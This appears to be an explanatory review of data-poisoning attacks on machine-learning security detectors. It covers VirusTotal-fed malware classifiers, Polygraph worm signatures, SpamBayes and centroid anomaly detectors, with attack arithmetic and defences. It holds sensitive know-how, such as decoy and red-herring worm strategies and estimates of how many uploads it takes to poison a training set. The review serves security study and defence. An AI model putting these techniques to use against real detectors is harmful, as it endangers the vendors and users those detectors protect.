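# Threat models for machine-learning security detectors trained on data from outside sources

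## How outside data reaches a security model and what a threat model must state

A machine-learning security detector is a program that classifies files or network traffic as harmful or harmless, using patterns that a training algorithm found in labelled examples. Antivirus products use detectors to check programs before they run, and intrusion detection systems use them to check traffic. The company that builds a detector seldom has enough examples of its own, so it also trains on telemetry, which consists of files, traffic records, logs and verdicts collected from machines or services. Some of these sources are open to anybody, so a person who wants the detector to fail can try to supply part of the training data.

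Poisoning means influencing a model by inserting or altering some of its training data. In evasion, the more familiar attack, the attacker changes an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when they targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. How seriously to take such an attack depends on its threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can do and cannot do.

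### From upload to release

VirusTotal is a Google-owned service that checks files, such as Windows programs, with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists. Any user can upload a file from a browser or with a script, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. VirusTotal sends the verdicts to the uploader and the scanning companies, which use them to improve their products, and it may share the file itself with paying customers. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) reports that an average of 1.03 million files a day were new to the service over one month in late 2021.

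The scanners often disagree, but a training set needs one label per file, and whatever assigns that label is the labelling source. It usually labels a file malicious if at least a certain number of engines flag it, but researchers have not agreed on a threshold. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal and found 50 that accepted a single detection, 15 that required five or more and two that required 40. Benchmarks vary too. In the original EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, every malicious file had more than 40 detections, according to *EMBERSim* (2023). For its successor, Joyce, Zak and colleagues, in *EMBER2024* (2025), required detections from at least five engines with no known business ties to each other. They labelled a file benign only if no engine flagged it in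 a re-scan at least 30 days after the first upload, and they discarded the files in between.

The choice of rule changes what an attacker has to do. Under the EMBER2024 rule, passing off a malicious file as benign requires about 70 engines to miss it a month later, while getting a harmless file labeled as malware requires five engines to flag it by mistake. The waiting period also matters, because engines can take days to detect a malicious file. In a year of data, van Liebergen's team found about 600,000 files that no engine flagged on first upload and at least four flagged later, with a median delay of seven days. A pipeline that copies the verdicts on day one would label those files benign. Yet 104 of the 115 papers in the survey by Zhu and colleagues relied on a single snapshot of the verdicts, which is safe only if the files are already fairly old.

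Next, a security company obtains the file. VirusTotal's */file/feed* documentation describes a live stream of every uploaded file, each available for download with its full report. According to VirusTotal, some entries also include scrambled information about the submitter. A buyer may therefore be able to link uploads without learning who sent them.

In a brochure for the feed, VirusTotal (2021) told customers not to train models on antivirus vendors' verdicts and then compete with those vendors. The poisoning literature usually assumes that a security company buys the files and copies the labels wholesale, which the platform thus asks at least some of its customers not to do. Companies may still do this, and the advice concerns the verdicts, not the files. But some vendors have labels of their own. Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, published data on nearly 20 million files from the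 security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs, with labels that drew on several sources and went through internal validation. Fooling a handful of VirusTotal's engines may have little effect on a detector built that way.

The next step is filtering. Joyce's team skipped files over 100 megabytes, discarded near-duplicates of files they had already chosen that week, and picked at random from the rest until they filled a weekly quota, such as 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious 32-bit Windows programs. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) write this stage as a function that marks each incoming file as benign, malicious or rejected. The filter they tested kept 84.5% of clean data.

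Feature extraction turns each surviving file into a fixed list of numbers. The EMBER2024 format uses 2,568 numbers for a Windows program, covering properties such as file size, byte frequencies, header fields and telltale strings. The company mixes the outside files with a smaller stock of its own vetted ones, trains the model and ships it to customers. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes this sequence as typical of the industry, and *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same sequence.

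### Other sources, and who labels them

Malware research focuses mostly on public scanning platforms, perhaps because outsiders can study them, but vendors have a larger source in their customers' machines. Van Liebergen's team compared the VirusTotal feed with one vendor's telemetry from tens of millions of Windows devices whose owners had opted in. In a single month, the telemetry covered 686.5 million distinct files, about 17 times as many as the feed, although it held only file hashes and other metadata. Anyone who runs the vendor's product, or gets a file onto a machine that runs it, can add to such data, but the vendor decides the labels.

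The two pools barely overlap. Only 1.2% of the files in the feed with at least four detections also appeared in the telemetry. In a random sample of one million files that the vendor had detected as malicious but that were missing from the feed, 89.1% had never reached VirusTotal. An attacker who floods VirusTotal may therefore have little influence on a detector whose training data comes mainly from customers.

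Honeypots are decoy machines with no legitimate users. Anyone who can reach one over the network can leave data on it. The operator usually labels that data either by presuming that all contact with a decoy is hostile or by sending captured files to VirusTotal, which relies on the same antivirus engines. Network sensors record real traffic, so anyone who can send packets across the monitored link can add to the data. Labels for traffic may come from an analyst or from existing detection rules. Often the traffic has no labels, because many anomaly detectors treat all traffic from some training period as normal.

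Shared threat feeds tend to be much smaller than VirusTotal. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) drew its 635,000 files from MalwareBazaar, a site where security workers exchange malware. Those files span more than three years of submissions, but VirusTotal receives more new files than that on an average day. A few thousand planted files would stand out more in a smaller feed, but they would also make up a larger share of it. Submitters offer their files as malware, and users of the feed can check them elsewhere, as the study did on VirusTotal. Large companies also swap files under private agreements, as Joyce and colleagues note. An outsider cannot join these exchanges directly, but files that one company collects from its customers can presumably reach another company this way.

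Partners in joint training have the most power over what they contribute. In federated learning, several organisations train on their own data and send model updates to a server, which combines them. Each partner chooses and labels its data, and the server receives only the update. A dishonest partner can also tamper with the update directly without changing its data, which NIST classes as model poisoning. Joining is harder for an attacker, because the other partners must first accept its organisation, or it must break into one they have already accepted.

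### Why defenders accept data from strangers

Harang and Rudd report that commercial malware models train on tens to hundreds of millions of files. Testing these models also takes a lot of data, because a detector that scans everything on a computer must have a very low false alarm rate. Harang and Rudd found that they needed 3 to 4 million test files to compare models reliably at such low rates.

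Severi's team argues that covering harmless software is the harder part. Its variety is endless and includes in-house tools, old versions of popular programs, and the same code built with different compilers. Van Liebergen's team cites earlier work in which 94% of the files in antivirus telemetry appeared on only one device, and harmless files in that group outnumbered malicious ones 80 to 1. A model trained on a narrow set of harmless programs is likely to raise false alarms on such rare files.

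Clean files are also hard to share. Harang and Rudd released their malware in disarmed form but withheld the benign files over intellectual property concerns, and contributors to VirusTotal may avoid uploading files they know to be clean because these can contain private data. Still, about half of the new files in the VirusTotal feed have no detections, which makes it one of the few large sources of probably harmless software that a company can buy. At a million files a day, the feed is too large to inspect by hand. It is also fresh. For malicious files seen both on customers' devices and on VirusTotal, the median lag between the two was 4.4 hours, which matters because detectors perform worse on malware newer than their training data.

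Some training sets take only their malicious half from VirusTotal. *Trust Under Siege*, by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, describes this as a common practice, with the benign half coming from moderated collections such as the Google Play Store for Android apps or the Chocolatey package repository for Windows programs. An attacker cannot get doctored files into the benign half of such a training set by uploading them to VirusTotal. Uploaded files can still enter the malicious half, including harmless programs that an attacker has altered so that enough engines flag them.

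### Goals, labels and two spaces

Poisoning attacks on detectors usually have one of three goals. An availability attack tries to make the detector too inaccurate to be of much use. A targeted attack tries to change the verdict on one or a few chosen items, such as a competitor's program. A backdoor attack trains the model to associate a hidden pattern, called the trigger, with the verdict the attacker wants.

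Severi's team defines the goal of a backdoor attack formally. Let F be the detector that clean data would have produced and F_b the poisoned one, where an output of 1 means malicious and 0 means benign. The attacker wants F_b(x) = F(x) for every ordinary file x, so that routine tests show nothing odd. For a malicious file x_b that contains the trigger, F(x_b) = 1, but the attacker wants F_b(x_b) = 0. The attacker therefore has to place the trigger in training files first and in the malware later. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data.

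Someone who uploads a file to VirusTotal cannot choose its label, although many early poisoning experiments gave the attacker that power. Clean-label poisoning works within this limit, because every inserted item carries the label an honest labeller would give it. To plant a backdoor, for example, an attacker can upload harmless programs that contain the trigger. Antivirus engines correctly don't flag them and a vendor correctly labels them benign, but the trigger still corrupts the model trained on them. Label spoofing instead alters an item so that the defender's own labelling source mislabels it.

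The last distinction is whether the attacker changes real objects or the lists of numbers that describe them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls these the problem space and the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns a file z into a vector of n numbers, x = φ(z). In theory, an attacker can choose the x that does the most damage, but φ for software normally has no inverse, so no formula converts that x back into a working program. φ is not differentiable either, so the attacker cannot search using gradients alone, which is the standard method for images.

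Changing one feature can also change others. If an attacker adds one more suspicious-looking string to a file, the file size and byte frequencies change, and both are features too. Pierazzi's team calls these by-products side-effect features. An experiment that edits x directly can leave them out, so a high success rate in feature space may be weak evidence of success with real files.

### Six questions for any threat model

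1. Where does the data enter? The answer should name the source and say which half of the training set it feeds. A route into the malicious examples is no use to an attacker who needs to plant benign ones.

2. Who assigns the labels, and can the attacker affect them? A partner in joint training labels its own data. Somebody who uploads to a scanning platform has to live with the engines' verdicts or provoke a wrong one.

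3. How much data can the attacker place? Papers usually give the poisoning rate, the share of the final training set that the attacker supplied. The absolute number matters as well, since 1% can mean a few hundred files or a million.

4. What does the attacker know? NIST's scale runs from white-box attacks, with full knowledge of the data and model, to black-box attacks with almost none, and the range in between is wide enough that the FAIL model of 2018 breaks it into separate dimensions. An attacker who cannot inspect the real model may train a surrogate, a stand-in built from whatever data is available, and hope that results carry over.

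5. What can the attacker modify? Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on changes to real objects: which transformations are available, what behaviour must survive them, whether the result looks plausible to a person, and whether it withstands preprocessing such as the removal of unused code. They wrote the list for evasion. It seems to carry over to backdoors with one relaxation, because a harmless training file need not do anything in particular, while the malware that later carries the trigger still has to work.

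6. What does the attacker want? Besides naming one of the three goals, the answer should say what has to stay intact. An attacker who needs the poisoned model to pass its tests and reach customers cannot afford a visible drop in accuracy.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up unless a source is cited. Suppose an attacker wants to place 6,000 files in a training set of 600,000, a poisoning rate of 1%. That total is realistic for research, since *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) reports 600,000 labelled training files in the 2018 edition of EMBER. If the defender collects 10% of uploads, 90% of the collected files get the label the attacker wants, and 50% of those survive filtering, each upload has a chance of 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.045 of reaching the training set with that label. The attacker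 would therefore need about 133,000 uploads (6,000 / 0.045).

That would be 13% of an average day's new files at VirusTotal in late 2021. Spread over three months it comes to roughly 1,500 uploads a day, or 0.14% of the flow, which might well go unnoticed unless someone grouped the files by submitter. The total is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Case | Collected | Desired label | Survive filtering | Files to place | Uploads needed |
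|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10% | 90% | 50% | 6,000 | 133,000 |
| Defender takes every upload | 100% | 90% | 50% | 6,000 | 13,300 |
| Defender samples lightly | 1% | 90% | 50% | 6,000 | 1.33 million |
| Labels seldom come out as wanted | 10% | 10% | 50% | 6,000 | 1.2 million |
| Filter treats the files like the clean data of Dolejš and colleagues | 10% | 90% | 84.5% | 6,000 | 78,900 |
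| Filter catches nearly all of them | 10% | 90% | 5% | 6,000 | 1.33 million |
| Attack needs a tenth as many files | 10% | 90% | 50% | 600 | 13,300 |
| 1% of a 100-million-file training set | 10% | 90% | 50% | 1 million | 22.2 million |

A paper may report success at a 1% poisoning rate on a research dataset, but the bottom row shows that the same rate for a large commercial model would take about as many new files as VirusTotal receives in three weeks. An attack that needs only a fixed number of files, whatever the size of the training set, would avoid this problem.

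EMBER2024 offers a rough check on whether 4.5% is a sensible overall yield. It took in 50,500 files a week for its training and test sets. If VirusTotal was still receiving new files at the 2021 rate of about 7.2 million a week, roughly 0.7% of them ended up in the dataset. At that rate, an attacker would need about 855,000 uploads on average to place 6,000 files. The comparison is crude because it mixes different years and file types, but it suggests that the starting assumptions overstate the attacker's yield, at least for a dataset that includes such a small share of uploads.

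Multiplying the three percentages also assumes that each upload's outcome is independent of the others, which is probably untrue of poisoned files. An attacker who needs thousands of them may well make small variations on a few originals. The near-duplicate check in EMBER2024 would then keep only one file from each cluster per week, however many the attacker sent. The steps can also conflict if the change that gives a file the desired label also causes the file to be discarded.

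Most poisoning experiments begin after all this. The researchers take a finished dataset, replace or add a chosen share of it, retrain the model and measure the damage. Exceptions include the filter test by Dolejš's team and the 60 altered files that Yang and colleagues submitted to VirusTotal to see what verdicts came back. Severi and colleagues describe their attackers unusually explicitly. They compare five, rating each one's knowledge of the features, the model's architecture, its parameters and the training data, along with its control over features and labels. They do not rate the share of uploads that gets through. An experiment that puts poisoned files straight into the training set in effect sets all three percentages to 100, and 6,000 uploads would then be enough.

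## Worm signatures, spam filters and anomaly detectors, 2006 to 2012

The researchers who ran the earliest poisoning experiments did model how hostile data gets into the training set. They worked on computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine by exploiting a flaw in server software. A worm can spread faster than an analyst can write a rule to block it, so several groups had built systems that collect suspicious traffic and automatically derive the rule, called a signature. These systems were vulnerable because they had to learn from the worm's traffic, and the worm's author chooses what that traffic contains.

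### How Polygraph learned a signature

Most of the early attacks targeted Polygraph, a 2005 research system. Earlier systems looked for one long string of bytes that appears in every copy of a worm, but a polymorphic worm re-encodes itself for each victim and may not contain such a string. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song studied more than fifteen software flaws and found that to exploit nearly all of them, an attacker must still send some fixed bytes, such as protocol keywords or part of the memory address that hijacks the program. Each fragment is too short to identify a worm reliably, but several together are enough.

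Polygraph watches network flows, where a flow is the reassembled content of one connection. A first-stage classifier sorts them into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. This classifier may be a honeypot or a rule that catches machines scanning the network, and it is usually too slow or too inaccurate to block traffic by itself. It serves only as the labelling source. Polygraph then extracts tokens, which are byte strings that recur in the suspicious pool, and builds three types of signature from them:

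- A conjunction signature matches a flow that contains every token on a list.
- A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order.
- A Bayes signature gives each token a score, which is higher the more common the token is in the suspicious pool compared with the innocuous one. It matches a flow if the scores add up to more than a threshold. Polygraph sets the threshold so that the signature matches no more than a chosen share of the innocuous pool.

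The first two types would fail if even one innocuous flow entered the suspicious pool, because the worm's tokens would no longer appear in every flow. Polygraph therefore groups the flows first. It starts with each flow in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose common signature matches the fewest innocuous flows.

This worked well on ordinary data. Three copies of a worm were enough to produce a signature. For one web-server exploit, the token-subsequence signature raised false alarms on 0.0008% of test flows, a tenth of the rate for the best single string. The Bayes signatures worked until innocent flows made up more than 80% of the suspicious pool, and the other two types still caught the worm after that, with some extra false alarms. But these innocent flows were sampled at random from normal traffic rather than designed to do damage.

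### Decoys that the first-stage classifier lets in

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, a 2006 paper by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, describes a worm that sends each victim a decoy flow along with the real infection attempt. The decoy exploits nothing and only has to end up in the pool of suspicious traffic used to generate signatures.

They argue that four common kinds of first-stage classifier would label the worm's decoys as suspicious. A honeypot treats everything it receives as suspicious. A scan detector marks the infected machine as a scanner and then collects whatever that machine sends. A double honeypot system lets one honeypot become infected and records its outgoing traffic, which includes the decoys. The fourth kind looks for unusual byte frequencies, and a decoy made by shuffling the worm's own bytes has nearly the same frequencies as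 the worm. The attack is therefore an early form of label spoofing.

The decoys exploit Polygraph's clustering. Each one shares random filler with the worm copy it travels with, and this filler is more distinctive than the fixed bytes that all copies share. Polygraph first merges the pairs whose shared bytes are most distinctive, so it tends to pair each worm copy with its decoy instead of with another copy. The resulting signature describes filler that the next copy will not contain.

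Bayes signatures are generated without clustering, so attacking them requires a different method. The decoys also carry overlapping fragments of strings that appear in 5% to 20% of legitimate requests. Each fragment has a score, so a legitimate request that contains the whole string gets the scores of all its fragments and can outscore the worm. In one test with ten worm copies and ten decoys, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also flagged 11.74% of the innocuous pool. With any higher threshold, the signature missed every copy.

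Polygraph's code was not public, so Perdisci's team wrote its own version from the published description. The innocuous pool held about 100,000 web requests from an academic network, and the suspicious pool held five simulated worm copies, each with one or two decoys. The team counted a conjunction or token-subsequence signature as defeated if it failed to match the worm, and a Bayes signature as defeated if catching the worm meant false alarms on more than 1% of the innocuous pool. They ran the test 45 times with one pair of strings in the decoys (set A) and 20 times with another pair (set B).

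| Share of runs in which the attack succeeded | Set A, one decoy per worm copy | Set A, two decoys | Set B, one decoy | Set B, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

The bottom row matters most, since a defender can generate all three types and deploy whichever one works. With one decoy per worm copy, or 50% noise, Polygraph produced no useful signatures in 20 of 45 runs in one set and 4 of 20 in another. These results don't quite support the claim by Perdisci and colleagues that this much noise can prevent useful signatures most of the time. Defeating Polygraph in most runs took two decoys per copy, or 67% noise, which is still well below the 80% random noise that the Bayes signatures had tolerated.

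Ten decoys were enough because the suspicious pool held only five other flows, which the worm had also sent. Placing thousands of files in a malware training set is a very different task.

Perdisci's team doubted that a defender could filter out the decoys by their strings, since the team had found about 300 usable strings and a worm could switch between them. A more accurate first stage is a better remedy. Dynamic taint analysis, for example, runs the vulnerable server and tracks whether bytes from the network end up controlling it. A decoy that exploits nothing would not be flagged, so it would never enter the pool. Perdisci's team left such tools out of the study because they have to run on the host and, in the team's view, do not work against worms that attack the operating system.

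### A worm that needs no labelling error

The same year, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own system in *Paragraph*. They assumed that the defender's first stage was perfect, so every flow in the suspicious pool could be a real infection attempt with the correct label. The attacker controls only what else the worm carries, which can include red herrings. These are features that the exploit does not need and that later copies can leave out.

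In the randomised version of the attack, each worm copy includes each of α red herrings with probability p. After the defender has collected s copies, about α·pˢ of the red herrings will have appeared in all of them by chance, so a conjunction signature will require them. The next copy contains every one of these with probability p raised to that number. The expected share of worm copies that the signature misses is therefore

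F(s) = 1 − p^(α·pˢ)

With α = 400 red herrings, each included in a copy with probability p = 0.995, and s = 100 samples, roughly 242 red herrings end up in the signature, since 0.995¹⁰⁰ is about 0.606. A new copy contains all 242 with probability 0.995²⁴², or about 0.30, so the signature misses about 70% of new copies even after training on 100 correctly labelled samples. The team built the attack into a real web-server exploit, whose padding had room for 400 red herrings, and the measured miss rates matched the formula.

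The other version is more damaging. Every copy of the worm starts out with all 400 red herrings, so the signature requires all 400. The worm then stops including one of them, and the signature catches nothing. When the defender updates the signature, the worm drops another red herring. To time these changes, the attacker has to find out when a new signature is in use, although dropping a red herring late does little harm to the attack.

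The team modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with a defender who monitors 1,000 addresses and distributes each new signature instantly. Until an effective signature is in place, the worm infects on average about one in 1,000 of the remaining machines for each sample the defender collects. The defender needs five samples to stop an ordinary polymorphic worm, which by then has infected 1 − 0.999⁵ of the machines, or 0.5%. Stopping a worm that drops its red herrings one by one takes 400 samples, by which time it has infected 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%. The randomised attack, with p = 0.999, infected 30.5%.

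These figures depend heavily on how many addresses the defender monitors. With 10,000 instead of 1,000, the same calculation gives 3.9% for the 400-sample attack. However, the calculation favors the defender by assuming instant distribution, and an attacker may have room for more than 400 red herrings.

Red herrings do not work against Bayes signatures, because Polygraph sets the threshold from the innocuous pool and extra features only raise the worm's score. The team proposed the correlated outlier attack for these signatures. The worm borrows features that occur together in a small share of normal requests, say 5%, and each copy carries only some of them. Normal requests that contain the whole set then outscore the worm, as in Perdisci's attack but without decoys. The attacker has to guess how common the features are in a pool it cannot see. The team calculated that the attack would work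 even if the guess were well off, but it did not report a test on a running system.

*Paragraph* also undermines a defence that *Polygraph* had suggested, which was to build the innocuous pool from traffic perhaps a month old so that an attacker could not have prepared it with a particular worm in mind. A patient attacker can send harmless traffic with meaningless features, wait for it to enter the pool, and then choose an exploit.

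The two attacks need different defences. Better labels would keep out Perdisci's decoys but would not stop red herrings, because the samples that contain them are already labelled correctly. A different learning algorithm can help with red herrings. Hamsa, a rival to Polygraph, stops adding tokens to a signature once the signature's false alarm rate is low enough. With the same 400 red herrings and 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of worm copies and Polygraph missed 70%.

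### Lower bounds for any pattern-extraction method

In 2008, Venkataraman, Blum and Song proved in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that an attacker can force a minimum number of mistakes on every algorithm that learns to generate signatures, even if all the labels are correct.

Suppose the true signature consists of n tokens. The attacker adds lookalikes for each token so that the algorithm has r equally plausible candidates for it, which makes rⁿ possible signatures. The algorithm sees one item at a time, classifies it as malicious or not, receives the correct answer and updates. The table gives the smallest number of mistakes the attacker can force. The last column is an invented example with four tokens, 64 candidates for each and base-2 logarithms.

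| Restriction on the algorithm | Mistakes the attacker can force | n = 4, r = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, either kind of error allowed | n log r | 24 |
| Randomised, either kind of error allowed | ½ n log r on average | 12 |
| No false alarms allowed | n(r − 1) missed attacks | 252 |
| No missed attacks allowed | rⁿ − 1 false alarms | 16,777,215 |

In the top row, the attacker can choose the items so that each mistake rules out only about half of the remaining signatures. An algorithm that must never raise a false alarm does much worse, because it has to require every candidate it has not yet ruled out, and the worm can discard the lookalikes one at a time, as in the dropped red herring attack. The row for this algorithm is the most realistic for many networks, because operators rarely accept a signature that blocks legitimate traffic.

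The bounds apply when the attacker can find convincing lookalikes for every token, and they weaken if the true tokens seldom appear together in normal traffic. If at most half of the true tokens appear together, the bound for linear separators, a common class of algorithms, falls to log₂ r, which is 6 in the example. Venkataraman and colleagues note that an existing algorithm, Winnow, makes at most about n(log r + log n) mistakes, but even a few dozen may be too many against a fast worm.

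### Mail that the filter always learns as spam

Attackers can also poison a detector so that it blocks things it should let through. Spam filters are a natural place to study this because anyone can send mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads that sorts messages into spam, legitimate mail and "unsure". They considered an organisation that retrains the filter on everyone's incoming mail regularly, perhaps once a week.

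They placed two limits on the attacker. It can write anything in the body of a message but cannot choose the headers, and every message it sends enters the training set as spam, as it would if a user labelled it by hand. Under these limits, the attacker cannot easily teach the filter to accept spam, but it can fill its messages with words common in legitimate mail so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. They noted that an attacker who could get its mail labelled as legitimate would have stronger options, but did not test any.

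SpamBayes gives each word w a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. To see why a small attack can work, suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 10 legitimate messages and one spam message. Adding 101 spam messages that contain the word raises its score from 0.09 to 0.91. For a common word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, the same number of added messages raises the score only from 0.09 to 0.23. So the attack mostly changes the scores of rarer words, and the filter bases its verdict on the words with the most extreme scores, up to 150 per message.

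An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can put a whole dictionary in each message. Nelson's team tried a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. With the Usenet list, a poisoning rate of 1% made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would probably turn off a filter that did this, which makes this an availability attack.

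The 1% figure is somewhat misleading because each attack message is enormous. At a rate of 2%, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail. At 1%, it would contain about three times as many, so the attacker would supply roughly three quarters of the text. A simple limit on message size might therefore stop this version of the attack.

An attacker who targets a particular message can send less text. Nelson's team gives the example of a contractor who wants to keep a client from seeing a rival's bid, and who sends spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. In tests on 20 target messages, they added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified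 the target 32% of the time. Most other mail would still arrive as usual during this targeted attack.

### A detector that keeps updating its centre

Many anomaly detectors that learn from unlabelled traffic keep training on whatever they accept as normal. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses how far an attacker can shift what such a detector accepts as normal. A longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012), extends the analysis.

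Their detector is very simple. It represents each web request as a point in space and keeps track of the centre c of the points in its training window. A new point x counts as normal if it lies within a fixed radius r of the centre. If so, the detector updates the centre:

c_new = c + (1/n)(x − c)

Here n is the size of the training window and r is the radius of the sphere. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies just outside the sphere. The attacker can add points but cannot change existing ones. The best strategy is to send points at the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the malicious request. The detector accepts each point, and the centre moves by r/n. If all the traffic comes from the attacker, the centre has moved i/n radii after i points.

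A detector that keeps all its old data is harder to shift, because each new point counts for less. If it starts with n points and the attacker adds i more, its centre moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance. For n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 points, compared with 3,000 for a detector that discards old data. But real exploits may not require such large shifts. The 20 that Kloft and Laskov tested needed shifts of 0.058 to 0.179 radii. A shift of 0.179 radii takes 196 points if the detector keeps its old data and 179 if it doesn't, so keeping the data would hardly have helped, and it would have prevented the detector from adapting to real changes in traffic.

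What does help is normal traffic. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from ordinary users otherwise. The ordinary points pull the centre back towards its original position, and the pull grows stronger the further the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov showed that the expected displacement after i points, in radii, is

E(D_i) = (1 − a_i) · ν/(1 − ν), where a_i = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i

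As i grows, a_i shrinks towards zero and the displacement approaches ν/(1 − ν). At that distance the two forces balance. If the malicious request needs a larger shift than this, the attack can be expected to fail however long it goes on. (The text of the 2012 paper prints this condition the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

The exploit that needed the largest shift, 0.179 radii, was an attack on Microsoft's IIS web server. If the attacker supplies 14% of the traffic, the limit on displacement is 0.14/0.86 = 0.163 radii, which is too little. At 16% the limit is 0.16/0.84 = 0.190, which is enough. The critical share is 0.179/1.179, or 15.2%. In Kloft and Laskov's simulation of this exploit, the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. With n = 1,000 and a share of 16%, the formula gives an expected displacement of 0.179 after about 3,340 requests, of which the attacker sends about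 535.

Across all 20 exploits, the critical share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov write that this could be a major obstacle for attackers on busy sites. It may not be one on a quiet site. The web server in their study received 145,069 requests in ten days, so an attacker would have needed to send only about 850 to 2,600 requests a day to reach those shares. A laptop could easily send that many, although the defender might notice if they all came from one address.

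The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The detector starts from clean data, ordinary traffic keeps the same average over time, and the detector accepts all ordinary points. The last one can fail, because a sphere that has moved far enough begins to reject ordinary traffic, and then less of it pulls the centre back. In the 2012 paper, Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the share of ordinary traffic that the detector rejects exceeds a limit α, the defender stops the attack and restores a safe earlier state. The limit on the expected displacement becomes

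(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 14% of the traffic, the formula gives 0.175 radii at α = 1%, still just short of the 0.179 needed for the IIS exploit. At α = 2.5% it gives 0.193, so it no longer rules out the attack. The safeguard also requires the defender to know which rejected requests were harmless, so someone usually has to check alarms.

Kloft and Laskov also strengthen the attacker by assuming that it knows the algorithm and the training data. They argue that this is reasonable for network traffic, because someone who can eavesdrop on the same server can collect roughly the same data as the detector. The assumption is harder to defend elsewhere. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), which deals with a general-purpose type of classifier, makes the same assumption but calls it generally unrealistic, though useful for a worst-case analysis.

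### Defences and what they assume

Nelson's team proposed a defence called reject on negative impact, or RONI, which tests each message before the filter learns from it. The defender draws a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from mail already in hand, trains the filter once with the new message and once without, and compares the errors on the validation set. The defender does this for five random draws and discards the message if it increases the errors too much on average.

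In a small test, RONI caught every dictionary message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with 4.4 for the most harmful ordinary spam message. A member of the SpamBayes mailing list soon suggested implementing the idea. Another member, Van Gasse (2008), replied in *interesting paper* that he was probably doing something similar by intuition whenever he trained his filter by hand.

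RONI works only if each hostile item does visible damage by itself and the damage shows up on data the defender already has. The focused attack breaks the second condition because it affects a future message that is not in the validation set, and Nelson and colleagues found that RONI could not distinguish the attack's messages from ordinary spam. An attacker might break the first condition by spreading the damage over many items that each do little. RONI also needs five test runs per item, which is manageable for an inbox, but a security company that took in a million files a day would need five million runs a day.

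The same team also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each round of training. This defense depends on an attack raising the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so that spam still scores higher. The defense kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but at a poisoning rate of 1% the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", leaving the user to sort it.

In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed micromodels for anomaly detectors. The defender divides the training traffic into short time slices and trains a small detector, called a micromodel, on each. The defender then runs every micromodel on all the training data, removes the items that too many of them flag as abnormal, and trains the final detector on the rest. Unlike RONI, this method needs no labels or validation set.

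The micromodel defence assumes that the attacker's data is confined to a minority of the time slices. A worm outbreak that lasts an hour would affect a few micromodels, and the rest would outvote them. An attacker who sends a steady 15% of the traffic for weeks, as in Kloft and Laskov's analysis, would be present in every slice, so most micromodels might well accept the attack data as normal. Cretu's team suggested comparing models from different sites, which would help as long as the attacker had not poisoned those sites too. StingRay, a targeted attack from 2018, got past both RONI and micromodels.

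## Shared malware samples, copied verdicts and evidence of real attacks, from 2010

Researchers staged all the attacks described so far. Most of the evidence that anyone has contaminated security data outside a laboratory comes from the antivirus industry, where companies constantly exchange files and verdicts. Much of it concerns automatic signature generators, which do for files roughly what Polygraph did for worm traffic, and less of it concerns trained models.

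### Ten harmless files and a false verdict

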